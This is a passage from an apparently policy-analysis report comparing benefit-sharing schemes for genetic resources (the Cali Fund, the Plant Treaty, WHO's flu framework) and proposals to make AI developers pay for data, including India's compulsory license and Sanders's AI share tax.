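The refusal was reasonable, since developing countries would have accepted new terms of access without knowing the price. But it left them with the contract that had brought in so little money. A subscription would have fixed that contract's worst defect, because a company would pay on its total seed sales and could not avoid payment by choosing breeders' rights over a patent. The Cali Fund doesn't require a signed contract, so it also covers companies that never request seed from the pool.

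### Data for training, testing and use

Deciding what counts as using data is harder still with AI. Lawson and colleagues distinguish between the training data a developer uses to set a model's weights, the testing data it uses to check how well the trained model works, and the data that somebody applying the finished model gives it to analyze.

Suppose a seed company trains a model on 100,000 plant genomes, tests it on 500 varieties whose drought tolerance farmers have measured in the field, and then applies it to one wheat variety from an Ethiopian village. The company changes a gene based on the model's output and sells the resulting wheat.

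Each of the 100,000 training genomes affected the model very slightly. The 500 test varieties may not have changed its weights, but the company could not have trusted the model without them. Each test variety may be worth far more than a training genome, but a payment owed only for training would not cover it. The village's wheat has the clearest link to the product, since the company chose it and can record the choice, just as an operator can log the web pages a chatbot looks up.

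Lawson and colleagues think AI that can explain its outputs might partly solve the problem. If a system showed how much each source had influenced a result, owners could agree on terms and shares. They recognize that most modern models cannot do this. Without that information, they expect every owner of input data to make a broad claim on the outputs, and developers to face so many overlapping contracts that useful data goes unused. They add that much biological data has no identifiable owner to sign a contract with.

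Current attribution methods are too weak to make contracts of that kind work, and better methods would not solve the problem of missing owners. Lawson and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to look for a trigger that does not depend on influence.

### Training, outputs or revenue

A charge on training works much like the Nagoya Protocol's rule on access. It is due at a definite moment, before the product exists, and applies even if the developer never makes money. But it would charge a university or start-up before either had earned anything, much as access rules delay biologists. The US Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) suggests that paying a percentage of revenue or profit, without a large sum up front, may suit smaller developers better.

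AI training also has a gap like the one for sequence data. A company can train a new model on an existing model's answers and get much of the benefit without copying the original books or recordings. It can also train in a country that doesn't charge. A rule that charged only for direct copying would raise less money as these methods spread.

A charge on outputs is closer to the Plant Treaty's rule on sales, and it exempts researchers who publish nothing commercial. How much it raises depends on which outputs count. If a company owed money only for outputs that draw on an identifiable work, very few outputs would qualify, and the treaty's 2 percent would be a reasonable guide to the result. Senftleben's levy avoids this problem by charging for any output that could replace human work, though such outputs are hard to define.

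Lawmakers might adapt the Plant Treaty's exemption to AI by excusing developers who release their models for anyone to download and improve, on the ground that they have given something back for others to use. That is a good argument for a research group that publishes its data and its model, but a weaker one for a company that releases last year's model and sells access to this year's. The lesson from seed is that lawmakers should define the exemption by the product that earns the money, and expect companies to structure their business to qualify for it.

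Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because companies already report it to tax offices and investors. It also removes the need to trace a developer's sources, and doesn't reward the developer for hiding them. But a company can be worth billions while earning little, and a revenue trigger would collect almost nothing from it until its sales grew. A firm that adds AI to a search engine or an office program can also argue that customers are paying for something else.

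Charging by the size of the whole company avoids the dispute over which revenue comes from AI, but it weakens the connection between the payment and what the company took. A large developer that had licensed all of its training data would owe as much as an equally large one that had licensed none, unless the law gave it credit for the licenses.

| Trigger | Closest precedent | Failure it avoids | Failure it risks |
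|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the material | Nagoya Protocol's contracts | Products that never earn a royalty, leaving the source with nothing | Delay and cost for researchers, and a way around through other models' outputs |
| An output or a sale | Plant Treaty's 0.77 percent | Charges on people who sell nothing | Exemptions and untraceable links that let most users out |
| Revenue from a line of products | Plant Treaty's 0.5 percent | The need to trace each product to its sources | Arguments over which revenue counts, and little money in the early years |
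| Size of the company | Cali Fund | Burdens on small firms, and arguments over which revenue counts | Companies that deny owing anything, since payment doesn't depend on use |

A law can combine triggers, since no single trigger would work for both the Ethiopian village and the 100,000 genomes. It could charge a royalty on revenue, add a payment for each web page that a chatbot looks up, and still require consent from archives and communities that have set terms.

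### India's compulsory license

India has the most detailed government proposal for a payment based on revenue. In April 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees copyright, set up a committee on generative AI. The first part of the committee's working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (DPIIT, 2025), came out that December. It records that most technology companies asked for a blanket exception allowing them to train on copyrighted works without paying, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licenses.

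The committee gave neither side what it wanted. Under its plan, which the law firm BananaIP summarizes in *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, AI developers would get a compulsory license to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not withhold their works. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue from AI systems trained on such works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it.

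One nonprofit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be copyright societies and similar organizations, one for each class of work. They would pass royalties on to anyone who had registered a work, including people who had not joined a society. The duty to pay would also cover companies already earning money from models they had trained. Without that rule, the developers that took the most before the law existed would keep an advantage over newcomers.

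The plan avoids several known failures. A developer would not need separate consent from each owner, whether there were 26 or 26 million, and would owe nothing until it had sales. Nobody would have to show that a model had learned from a particular book. In exchange, owners would lose the power to refuse. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), an article on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, criticizes this as a forced license.

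SpicyIP also points out that only registered works would earn money. A poet who posts in Marathi and has never heard of the registry would get nothing, even though the developer had paid for a license that covered those poems. Takshashila (2026), an Indian think tank, expects most of the benefit to go to large aggregators. It cites the lawyer Rahul Matthan's warning that much of the revenue would end up in a "black box," the industry's term for royalties that societies cannot match to an owner. The Indian plan moves the problem of tracing from payment to distribution, which makes royalties easier to collect but leaves the poet no better off.

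Banerjee (2026), in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, a submission from the consumer group CUTS International, also criticizes revenue as a trigger. The submission calls it a blunt instrument because AI often makes other work more productive instead of earning money separately. A royalty on revenue would then have little to do with how much copyrighted material a company had used. This criticism is correct, but it applies to every trigger simple enough to administer. Banerjee also warns that complicated uniform rules favor large companies over new ones. That problem is easier to address, because the law could exempt firms below a certain revenue, as the Cali Fund exempts small companies.

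A more serious weakness of India's rule is that it charges royalties on global revenue. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion worldwide and $40 million in India. A 1 percent royalty on global revenue would come to $20 million, half of its Indian sales, and the developer might leave India. If forty countries charged the same royalty, the developer would owe 40 percent of its revenue for largely the same training. In Lima, some members of the Plant Treaty worried that overlapping schemes could lead to double payments, and the design of India's rule would create them. A charge on sales within India would bring in less from each company but could coexist with similar laws elsewhere.

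India's IT ministry supported the plan, but Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception that owners could opt out of. On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal took the preliminary view that the training was fair dealing, and thought that requiring licenses from many sources would make language models unviable.

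The ruling is provisional and does not establish that AI companies never need licenses in India, and Parliament could still create a royalty. But it makes a compulsory license less attractive to developers, who would accept one mainly to avoid being sued. If training is already lawful, they would see the royalty as a new tax.

The committee had promised the second part of its paper, on works that AI produces, within two months of the first. In October 2026 the committee had not prepared the second part and had fallen silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). India therefore has no license, collecting body or rate.

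A study for the European Parliament (2025) also supports the idea. It found that a compulsory license with a royalty set by a regulator did better than the realistic alternatives under most of its assumptions. But it found that users of AI products, rather than developers, would bear most of the cost. That would be true of most royalties on revenue, and it matters to anyone who wants the money to come out of developers' profits.

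Australia is also considering compulsory licensing, alongside collective licenses and quotas. On November 2, 2026, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and other creative groups, wrote to the prime minister to object. It predicted that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and that voluntary deals with developers would end. Choosing a good trigger would not save those deals, because a developer with a legal right to use everything has little reason to pay a newspaper more than the official rate.

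## Making users pay

Whatever event triggers a payment, someone has to collect it from a company that would rather not pay. For genetic resources, governments have asked companies to pay voluntarily, made payment a condition of something the companies need, and required payment by law. Stronger obligations have not consistently raised more money.

| Scheme | Why a company would pay | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
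| Cali Fund | Governments ask it to | $7,085 in the first 20 months |
| WHO's influenza framework | It needs the WHO's virus laboratories | More than $200 million in the first decade |
| Plant Treaty | It signed a contract to get seed | About 2 percent of contributions to the treaty's fund |
| Brazil's biodiversity law | The law requires it | About $80,000 a year on average |

Brazil exempts many companies, and seed companies can avoid the Plant Treaty's contract by getting their seed elsewhere, so these figures don't prove that legal duties fail. But the scheme that raised the most money is run by a collector that controls something companies need every year.

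### The Cali Fund

The Nagoya Protocol covers only physical material, not sequence data. American, European and Japanese institutions jointly run the main public databases, which let people download sequences without an account. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) describes drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies using such databases for free and selling profitable products based on the data.

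National laws could not close this gap. In *When science meets sovereignty*, Strobeyko reviewed 14 national access laws, focusing on data about viruses and other pathogens. He argues that a state's control over access at its borders suits samples but not data that crosses borders in bulk. A company that dislikes one country's conditions can also look for similar material in a country with fewer conditions.

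The biodiversity convention's members agreed on a common fund in 2022 and settled its terms in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. According to Third World Network, delegates adopted the decision on the morning of November 2, before the conference lost its quorum and had to stop. The fund opened in February 2025.

It applies to publicly available sequence data that no earlier contract covers. Governments ask for money from companies in industries that benefit directly or indirectly from such data. The listed industries include drugs, food supplements, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and technical services related to sequence data, including AI. A company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed at least two of these thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Smaller companies, universities, public research institutes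 and public databases don't have to pay.

The suggested payment is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue, which are equal for a company whose profit is a tenth of its revenue. A cosmetics maker with sales of $2 billion and a profit of $300 million would owe $3 million based on profit and $2 million based on revenue. If companies may choose, those with profits above a tenth of revenue will pay on revenue, and those that lose money will choose profit and pay nothing. At least half of the money should go to needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves.

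A preparatory document mentioned possible income of $1 billion a year. At the revenue rate, companies with combined sales of $1 trillion would have to pay in full to raise that much. By October 20, 2026, the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI had paid $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085. Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

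If the three contributors paid at the suggested rates, each has revenue of about $5 million or less, too small for governments to expect a contribution. That would mean the large companies the fund was meant to collect from have paid nothing. One company with sales just over $50 million would owe about $50,000, seven times the fund's total receipts.

### Why companies have held back

Compliance with the 2024 decision is voluntary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) noted that it had non-binding elements and only indicative payments. The decision invites governments to adopt laws or incentives, but Pakhi Das of the organization Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had such a law or was discussing one. The United States, home to many of the largest drug and AI companies, has never joined the convention.

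The most convincing reason for holding back came from Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI, who told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. If two drug companies each sell $10 billion worth of medicine a year and only one pays the fund $10 million, the other has $10 million more to spend on research or advertising. A law that charged both would remove this disadvantage, so even a company that likes the fund has reason to wait for such a law.

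Companies also fear paying twice. The fund is supposed to give contributors a certificate showing they shared benefits for the public data they used. Brazilian or Indian law determines whether the certificate protects a company from a claim there, so companies want governments to promise to accept the certificates. The demand is fair, because as of October 2026 the fund's steering committee had not started issuing certificates, and contributors got only a receipt.

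According to Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India, companies' main objection is the lack of safeguards on how the fund will spend their money. This objection is weaker because the fund doesn't have enough money to spend. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, which represents drug companies, objects to the mechanism's design. Its director of innovation policy, Guilherme Cintra, said the mechanism overlaps with existing law and relies on inaccurate assumptions about how researchers use data to discover medicines.

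Cintra has a point, because a company pays on its total sales, even if most of those sales come from drugs that chemists found decades ago without any sequence data. But a company that accepted the principle and disliked the calculation could have paid only on the products it thought relevant, and no large drug company had done so.

### The Yerevan decision

Three days before the Yerevan conference of October 2026 ended, its president asked ministers to resolve what negotiators had left unsettled about the fund. In a letter titled *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to pay only on products that use sequence data, and whether the fund should issue certificates and distribute money at once or wait for better rules.

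Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026), the president proposed compromises on the hardest points and adopted them when nobody objected. The terms below come from the draft decision on sequence data that the president submitted, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. Delegates may have changed some of the wording before adopting it.

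The draft keeps the indicative rates of 1 percent of profit and 0.1 percent of revenue. It postpones the choice between total revenue and particular products as the basis for payment by commissioning a study and creating a working group, if funding is available. It also invites comments on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, two years after governments began asking companies to pay for such use.

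There was more progress on certificates. The steering committee may issue them each year on a trial basis, but only to companies that pay at the suggested rates. Governments are to report how their own laws would need to change to recognize the certificates. The certificates partly address the complaint about paying twice, but they won't reassure cautious lawyers because no court has to accept them.

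The draft lets the committee distribute money before the next conference only if the fund reaches $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it held in October. Members will review the whole mechanism in Ecuador in 2028. The CBD secretariat's closing press release listed nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding but didn't mention the Cali Fund.

The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the mechanism must not become another way to extract and sell genetic resources without prior informed consent. The fund can't prevent that, because it deals with data that anyone may already download. A community would receive money if any came in, but could not refuse to let the data be used.

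### Virus samples for vaccine makers

The WHO's member states adopted its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, as a result of Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples. National laboratories had long sent samples to a WHO-coordinated network, which supplied vaccine makers with suitable virus strains. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians might not have been able to afford that vaccine. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, so they agreed to negotiate.

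The framework that resulted has two parts. One is a contract that a company must sign to get samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10 percent of the vaccine they make during a pandemic, reserving at least 10 percent at affordable prices, and licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed contracts, together promising over 400 million doses. These promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since the framework began.

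The other part is an annual payment in cash by companies that use the network. The framework sets the total at half the network's running costs, which the WHO put at about $56.5 million a year:

annual contribution = 0.5 × $56.5 million ≈ $28 million

The companies share that total according to their sales of flu products. A company whose share was a tenth would pay $2.8 million, regardless of which samples it received that year or whether any of them led to a product. The network therefore doesn't need to trace a particular vaccine to Indonesia or Vietnam. The companies paid more than $200 million in the first decade.

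The framework is a resolution of the WHO's members and doesn't bind companies as a law would. Companies pay because they need the network. Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need new strains twice a year, and the network is the only practical source. There are few of these companies and the WHO knows them well, so a missing payment is obvious. The payments are also small next to flu vaccine sales of several billion dollars a year.

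The contract has the same gap for sequence data as the Nagoya Protocol, so a company that builds a vaccine from a published sequence may never have to promise any doses. As more companies make vaccines this way, the WHO will have less to withhold from them.

### The pandemic agreement and the high seas treaty

The WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It would extend the exchange of samples for benefits beyond flu to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests during an emergency, at least half of that as donations, and would pay an annual contribution. The details are left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026.

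WHO member states have not finished the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). In November they repeated their commitment to have it ready for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Governments cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, so nobody yet owes anything under the agreement.

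The annex is meant to cover genetic sequences as well as samples, and sequences are much harder to withhold. Strobeyko would use binding, standardized contracts for samples but leave data open, and impose duties only when a company publishes, applies for a patent or sells a product. He also wants users to disclose which data they relied on, and he wants several schemes to accept the same certificates, so that a company doesn't pay both the WHO and the Cali Fund for the same sequence. His plan would keep data moving in an emergency. But countries would give up the option of refusing to share, which made the flu framework possible, and companies would pay only if governments enforced the later duties.

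The high seas treaty, in force since January 2026, covers genetic resources from ocean areas that belong to no country, and sequence data on them. Companies may eventually pay when they sell products, but the treaty's members must first agree on how. Until they do, each developed member must make an annual payment to a special fund equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget.

Charging governments is practical because they are easy to find and treaty members have already agreed to pay. But taxpayers then pay for what companies take, and the amounts depend on the cost of running a secretariat, not on the value of the sponges or microbes collected. Once governments have paid, they may also feel less urgency about collecting from companies. An AI fund could start in the same way, with contributions from the countries that host the largest developers, but the United States, which hosts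 many of them, has not joined the high seas treaty.

### Claude agents and the DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system does. The controversy was about scientific credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying.

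The organisms in those databases also came from particular places, so the search is a good test of whether the Cali Fund applies to AI. Public sequences fall within its scope unless an earlier contract covers them. Anthropic is far above the thresholds for sales and assets, so it qualifies whether or not it makes a profit. Governments listed AI services related to sequence data among the industries that should pay. Their decision covers indirect benefits as well as direct ones, so it would apply even though most of Anthropic's customers use Claude for writing code and other work unrelated to biology. On a plain reading, then, Anthropic would be expected to contribute, although nobody could compel it to.

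The amount a developer would owe is much less certain. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion would owe $30 million at 0.1 percent of revenue. It would owe nothing under the profit rate if it made a loss. If governments let companies pay only on products that use sequence data, it would owe nothing for the enzymes until somebody sold something based on them. It might still owe a little on subscriptions sold to biologists. Anthropic was not among the three companies that had paid by October.

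Like a chatbot's web searches, a search of this kind can be logged, and many database entries record where the organism was collected. If the enzymes turn out to be valuable, it may be possible to identify the country or community that the organism came from. The Cali Fund ignores this information and pools all contributions. That is sensible when a company uses millions of sequences and can't trace its results to any one of them, but it is less fair to a community whose hot spring was the source of a valuable enzyme.

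### What AI companies have offered

In 2020, before AI had produced much to share, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed voluntary sharing in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. In the paper's illustration, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything higher.

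World output is now around $120 trillion, so payments would begin at $120 billion in annual profit. A company that earned $200 billion would owe 1 percent of the last $80 billion, or $800 million. One that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

The idea was to get companies to promise early, while such profits seemed unlikely and signing cost almost nothing. A company that signs is in the same bargaining position as a country that licenses a plant before anyone knows whether it is worth anything, except that here the uncertainty helps the public. But somebody has to be able to enforce the promise, and a company could move profits to another firm that never signed. No leading developer is known to have adopted the clause.

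Anthropic has since made an offer that doesn't depend on enormous profits. On October 18, 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $100 billion, the first commitment would be worth $5 billion. At a value of $150 billion, the board could raise the share to 7 percent, worth $10.5 billion.

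Even the lower figure in that example would equal about 180 years of flu contributions, so voluntary payments are evidently not always small. Unlike with the Cali Fund, the company keeps control of the money. Anthropic will own the fund as a limited liability company, a form it chose over a tax-exempt charity so that it can give in several ways, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It says the fund might help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, for example, and won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

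EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided as of October 26. Unless the eventual rules provide otherwise, no writer, worker or community will have a right to any of the money, and the board will decide whether the stake grows. The shares will produce cash only when the fund sells them or the company pays dividends.

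The offer is therefore a gift, which Anthropic explains by its public mission. It may do more good than any scheme in the table above, but governments should not count it as evidence that developers will accept a duty to pay. Companies told the Cali Fund that they wanted to know how it would use their money, and a company that owns the fund will know. Four months earlier, Sanders had asked for the public itself to own a far larger stake.

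### What a government can withhold from a model company

Indonesia had virus samples that vaccine makers needed and could get nowhere else, and because the virus kept changing, they would need new samples the next year. Most owners of training data are in a weaker position. A developer that has copied a novel can keep using it without going back to the novelist, and a model trained on a song in 2023 still retains what it learned from it.

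The exception is material that goes out of date. Chatbots need the latest news, current prices and recent answers to programming questions, and the publishers of these can keep charging for new material. The owner of an archive that has never been online can also charge for it, but only once. So a scheme that relies on withholding data will pay newspapers and large forums fairly well, but do very little for the people who wrote older web pages.

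Governments can also withhold market access, their own contracts for AI services, and approval for data centers. Or they can offer protection from lawsuits. A country could shield developers who pay into a fund from copyright claims over training, while others could still be sued. That would give companies a reason to pay, much as a certificate would for the Cali Fund if national courts had to accept it. As with India's proposed license, the offer would lose its appeal if courts found that the training was lawful anyway.

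Companies may threaten to leave a market that charges them. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off, and a company that left would lose them to its competitors.

Smaller countries have reason to take threats of withdrawal seriously. Canada passed a law in 2023 that required large platforms to pay news publishers for the links and excerpts they carried. Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed news from both services in Canada and owed nothing. Google had more to lose by removing news, because a search engine is much worse without it, while Facebook's users could manage. An AI developer facing a charge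 would probably also compare the cost with what it would lose by withdrawing.

AI companies can avoid a charge on training or on locally booked profits by moving their training or headquarters abroad. Moving does not let them avoid a charge on sales to residents, such as Senftleben's levy. Vaccine makers could not avoid the flu contribution by moving either, because they get their virus samples from the same network wherever their factories are.

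The harder obstacle is often the company's home government. Canada also planned a 3 percent tax on the digital revenue that large companies earned from Canadian users. In June 2025, days before the first payments were due, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it without the companies having to move or even threaten to.

A group of countries can resist pressure better than one country can, but the record of joint action is also mixed. About 140 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals, under which other countries could collect the difference if a company shifted its profits to a lower-tax country. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt companies based in the United States from the main parts of the tax. The United States would also have to tolerate an AI levy on its companies abroad.

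Kenya alone would therefore have little chance of collecting from a leading developer that didn't want to pay, while the European Union would have a good chance. A bloc of African states could improve its odds by charging a modest rate on local sales, so that the developer would be better off paying than withdrawing. It could also refuse government contracts to companies without a certificate. If its ministries and state firms bought $300 million of AI services a year, a developer asked for 1 percent of its sales in the region would have a clear commercial reason to pay.

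## Setting the amount

African states that agreed to ask a developer for 1 percent would still have to decide what the 1 percent applies to. Schemes for traditional knowledge and genetic resources have based their percentages on profits, sales, patent royalties or the price farmers get for a crop. The choice of base has usually affected the payment more than the percentage has.

### Rates and their bases

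Suppose a company sells $100 million worth of a plant product directly to consumers each year. It makes a profit of $10 million, pays farmers $5 million for the plants, and pays a patent owner a royalty of $3 million. The last column of the table gives the yearly payment on those sales under each scheme.

| Scheme | Rate | Base | Payment in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's Law 27811 | At least 10 percent | Gross sales, before tax | $10 million |
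| Brazil's biodiversity law | 1 percent, or as little as 0.1 percent under a sector agreement | Net revenue from the product | $1 million, or $100,000 |
| Plant Treaty, single product | 0.77 percent | Sales of a restricted seed variety | $770,000, if the product is seed |
| Plant Treaty, whole crop | 0.5 percent | All the company's seed sales of that crop | $500,000, if the product is seed |
| Hoodia agreement, royalties | 6 percent | The patent owner's royalty income | $180,000 |
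| Hoodia agreement, milestones | 8 percent | Payments to the patent owner during development | Nothing, since these come before sales |
| Cali Fund | 1 percent or 0.1 percent | Profit or revenue | $100,000 either way |
| Rooibos agreement | 1.5 percent | Farm-gate price | $75,000 |
| WHO's influenza framework | 50 percent | Running costs of the virus network | A share of about $28 million, if the company sells flu products |

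The San's 6 percent of royalties would have produced less than a fifth as much money as Brazil's full rate of 1 percent of sales. The agreement on rooibos, a South African herbal tea, bases payments on the farm-gate price, which is what growers receive. If a brand doubled its shop price but paid growers the same, payments under the agreement would not change.

The base also determines when the money arrives. The San got some money from milestone payments while the hoodia drug was in development, but nothing from royalties.

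A charge on sales takes a larger share of profit in some industries than in others. A supermarket that keeps 3 cents of each dollar as profit would lose a third of its profit to a 1 percent charge, while a drug company that keeps 30 cents would lose a thirtieth. A charge on profit would take the same share from both, but companies can lower the profit they report, for example by paying high fees to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

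### One percent of OpenAI's revenue

At the end of November 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The two rates that companies can choose between in the Cali Fund give very different results when both apply to revenue:

0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million

1% × $50 billion = $500 million

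Five hundred million dollars a year comes to about six cents per person worldwide. A 1 percent charge on AI companies' revenue would pay everyone $100 a year only if their combined annual revenue reached $83 trillion, about 70 percent of the world's annual output.

A charge on profit would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

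Even revenue needs a careful definition. Landymore explains that OpenAI calculates its annualized revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. A tax office would more likely base its charge on money received in the past twelve months, which would be much less than the annualized figure for a company whose revenue grew by half between the second and third quarters.

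A law would also have to say how to count sales through partners, such as cloud companies that resell a model and keep part of the price. In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. At a rate of 1 percent, the $20 billion difference would change the amount owed by $200 million a year. If each company could use its own method, Anthropic would owe more than OpenAI on identical sales through partners.

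Developers have so far received far more from investors than they have earned in profit, so the nearest equivalent of a milestone payment would be a charge on the capital they raise. A 1% charge on the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November 2026 would have yielded $810 million, more than the same charge on a year of OpenAI's revenue. But a company goes public only once, and a charge on earlier fundraising would also fall on start-ups that later fail.

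### Half the shares

Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would tax ownership, so it would work even when companies have no profit. Companies would pay a single tax of 50 percent in shares. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a pool of investments that a government owns.

The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are the money a company takes in before costs, so companies that lose money would still owe the tax. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline mistakes a yearly payment for a monthly one, companies would issue new shares until the government held half. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion, halving each existing shareholder's portion. The government would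 also take part of any later issue to keep its half from shrinking.

The bill would cover data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics, according to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Companies that moved abroad would still owe the tax if their management stayed in the United States or most of their shareholders stayed the same. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* adds that a model would count only if its developer trained it with more than a set amount of computing power.

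A commission of seven, nominated by the president from names that Congress supplies, would manage the fund and vote its shares. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of its market value. In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that this could give everyone in the country more than $1,000:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

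$350 billion ÷ 345 million people ≈ $1,014

The arithmetic is correct. The payment depends, however, on the $7 trillion estimate and on the fund finding $350 billion in cash every year.

If half of the companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies together are worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for much less than that. OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*), and Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. Half of the shares in those two companies would pay each American about $200 a year.

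Most of the fund would have to come from other companies, including hardware makers. Reason lists Nvidia, Tesla and Dell among those the bill would cover, and Nvidia alone is worth about $5 trillion. Sanders's argument from collective knowledge applies directly to companies that train models on people's writing, but only indirectly to a company that sells chips to those companies.

Raising cash for the fund's payments is a bigger problem, because companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The summary doesn't explain where the cash would come from, and the obvious way to raise it is to sell shares. Every year, the fund would have to sell more than four times as much stock as was sold in Anthropic's listing, the largest in history. Sales on that scale would probably push prices down. They would also gradually reduce the public's stake, unless companies had to issue new shares to replace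 those sold.

When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies never made a profit, he replied, "We will see what happens," and added that the public could not lose money because it would get the shares for free (Munis, 2026, *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). But the public could lose income. If AI shares fell by a quarter, the yearly payment would drop to about $760.

Such payments can vary a lot from year to year. Alaska's oil fund paid residents more than $3,200 each in 2022 and set the 2026 payment at $1,200, according to the sovereign wealth fund scholar Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Alaska's fund holds about $123,000 for each resident and Sanders's would hold about $20,000, yet the payments would be similar because Alaska also uses its fund to support the state budget. Sanders's bill would likewise let Congress spend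 the payout on health care, education or housing, which would reduce the checks.

### Objections to the share tax

Reason argues that the bill would lower the company valuations its fund depends on. The government's representatives on company boards would have to vote for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt shareholders, so investors would pay less for the shares. It may still be right for a company to give up profit for safety, but the fund would then be worth less than $7 trillion.

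Other critics worry that the government would care too much about the share price. The essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that public ownership would encourage the government to clear away regulations and suppress competition, because the public's stake would gain value when Nvidia did. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, says the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. The bill's voting duties partly address this concern, but they bind the government's board representatives, not members of Congress. Voters who received $1,000 a year from AI shares might also punish a politician whose safety law made the shares fall.

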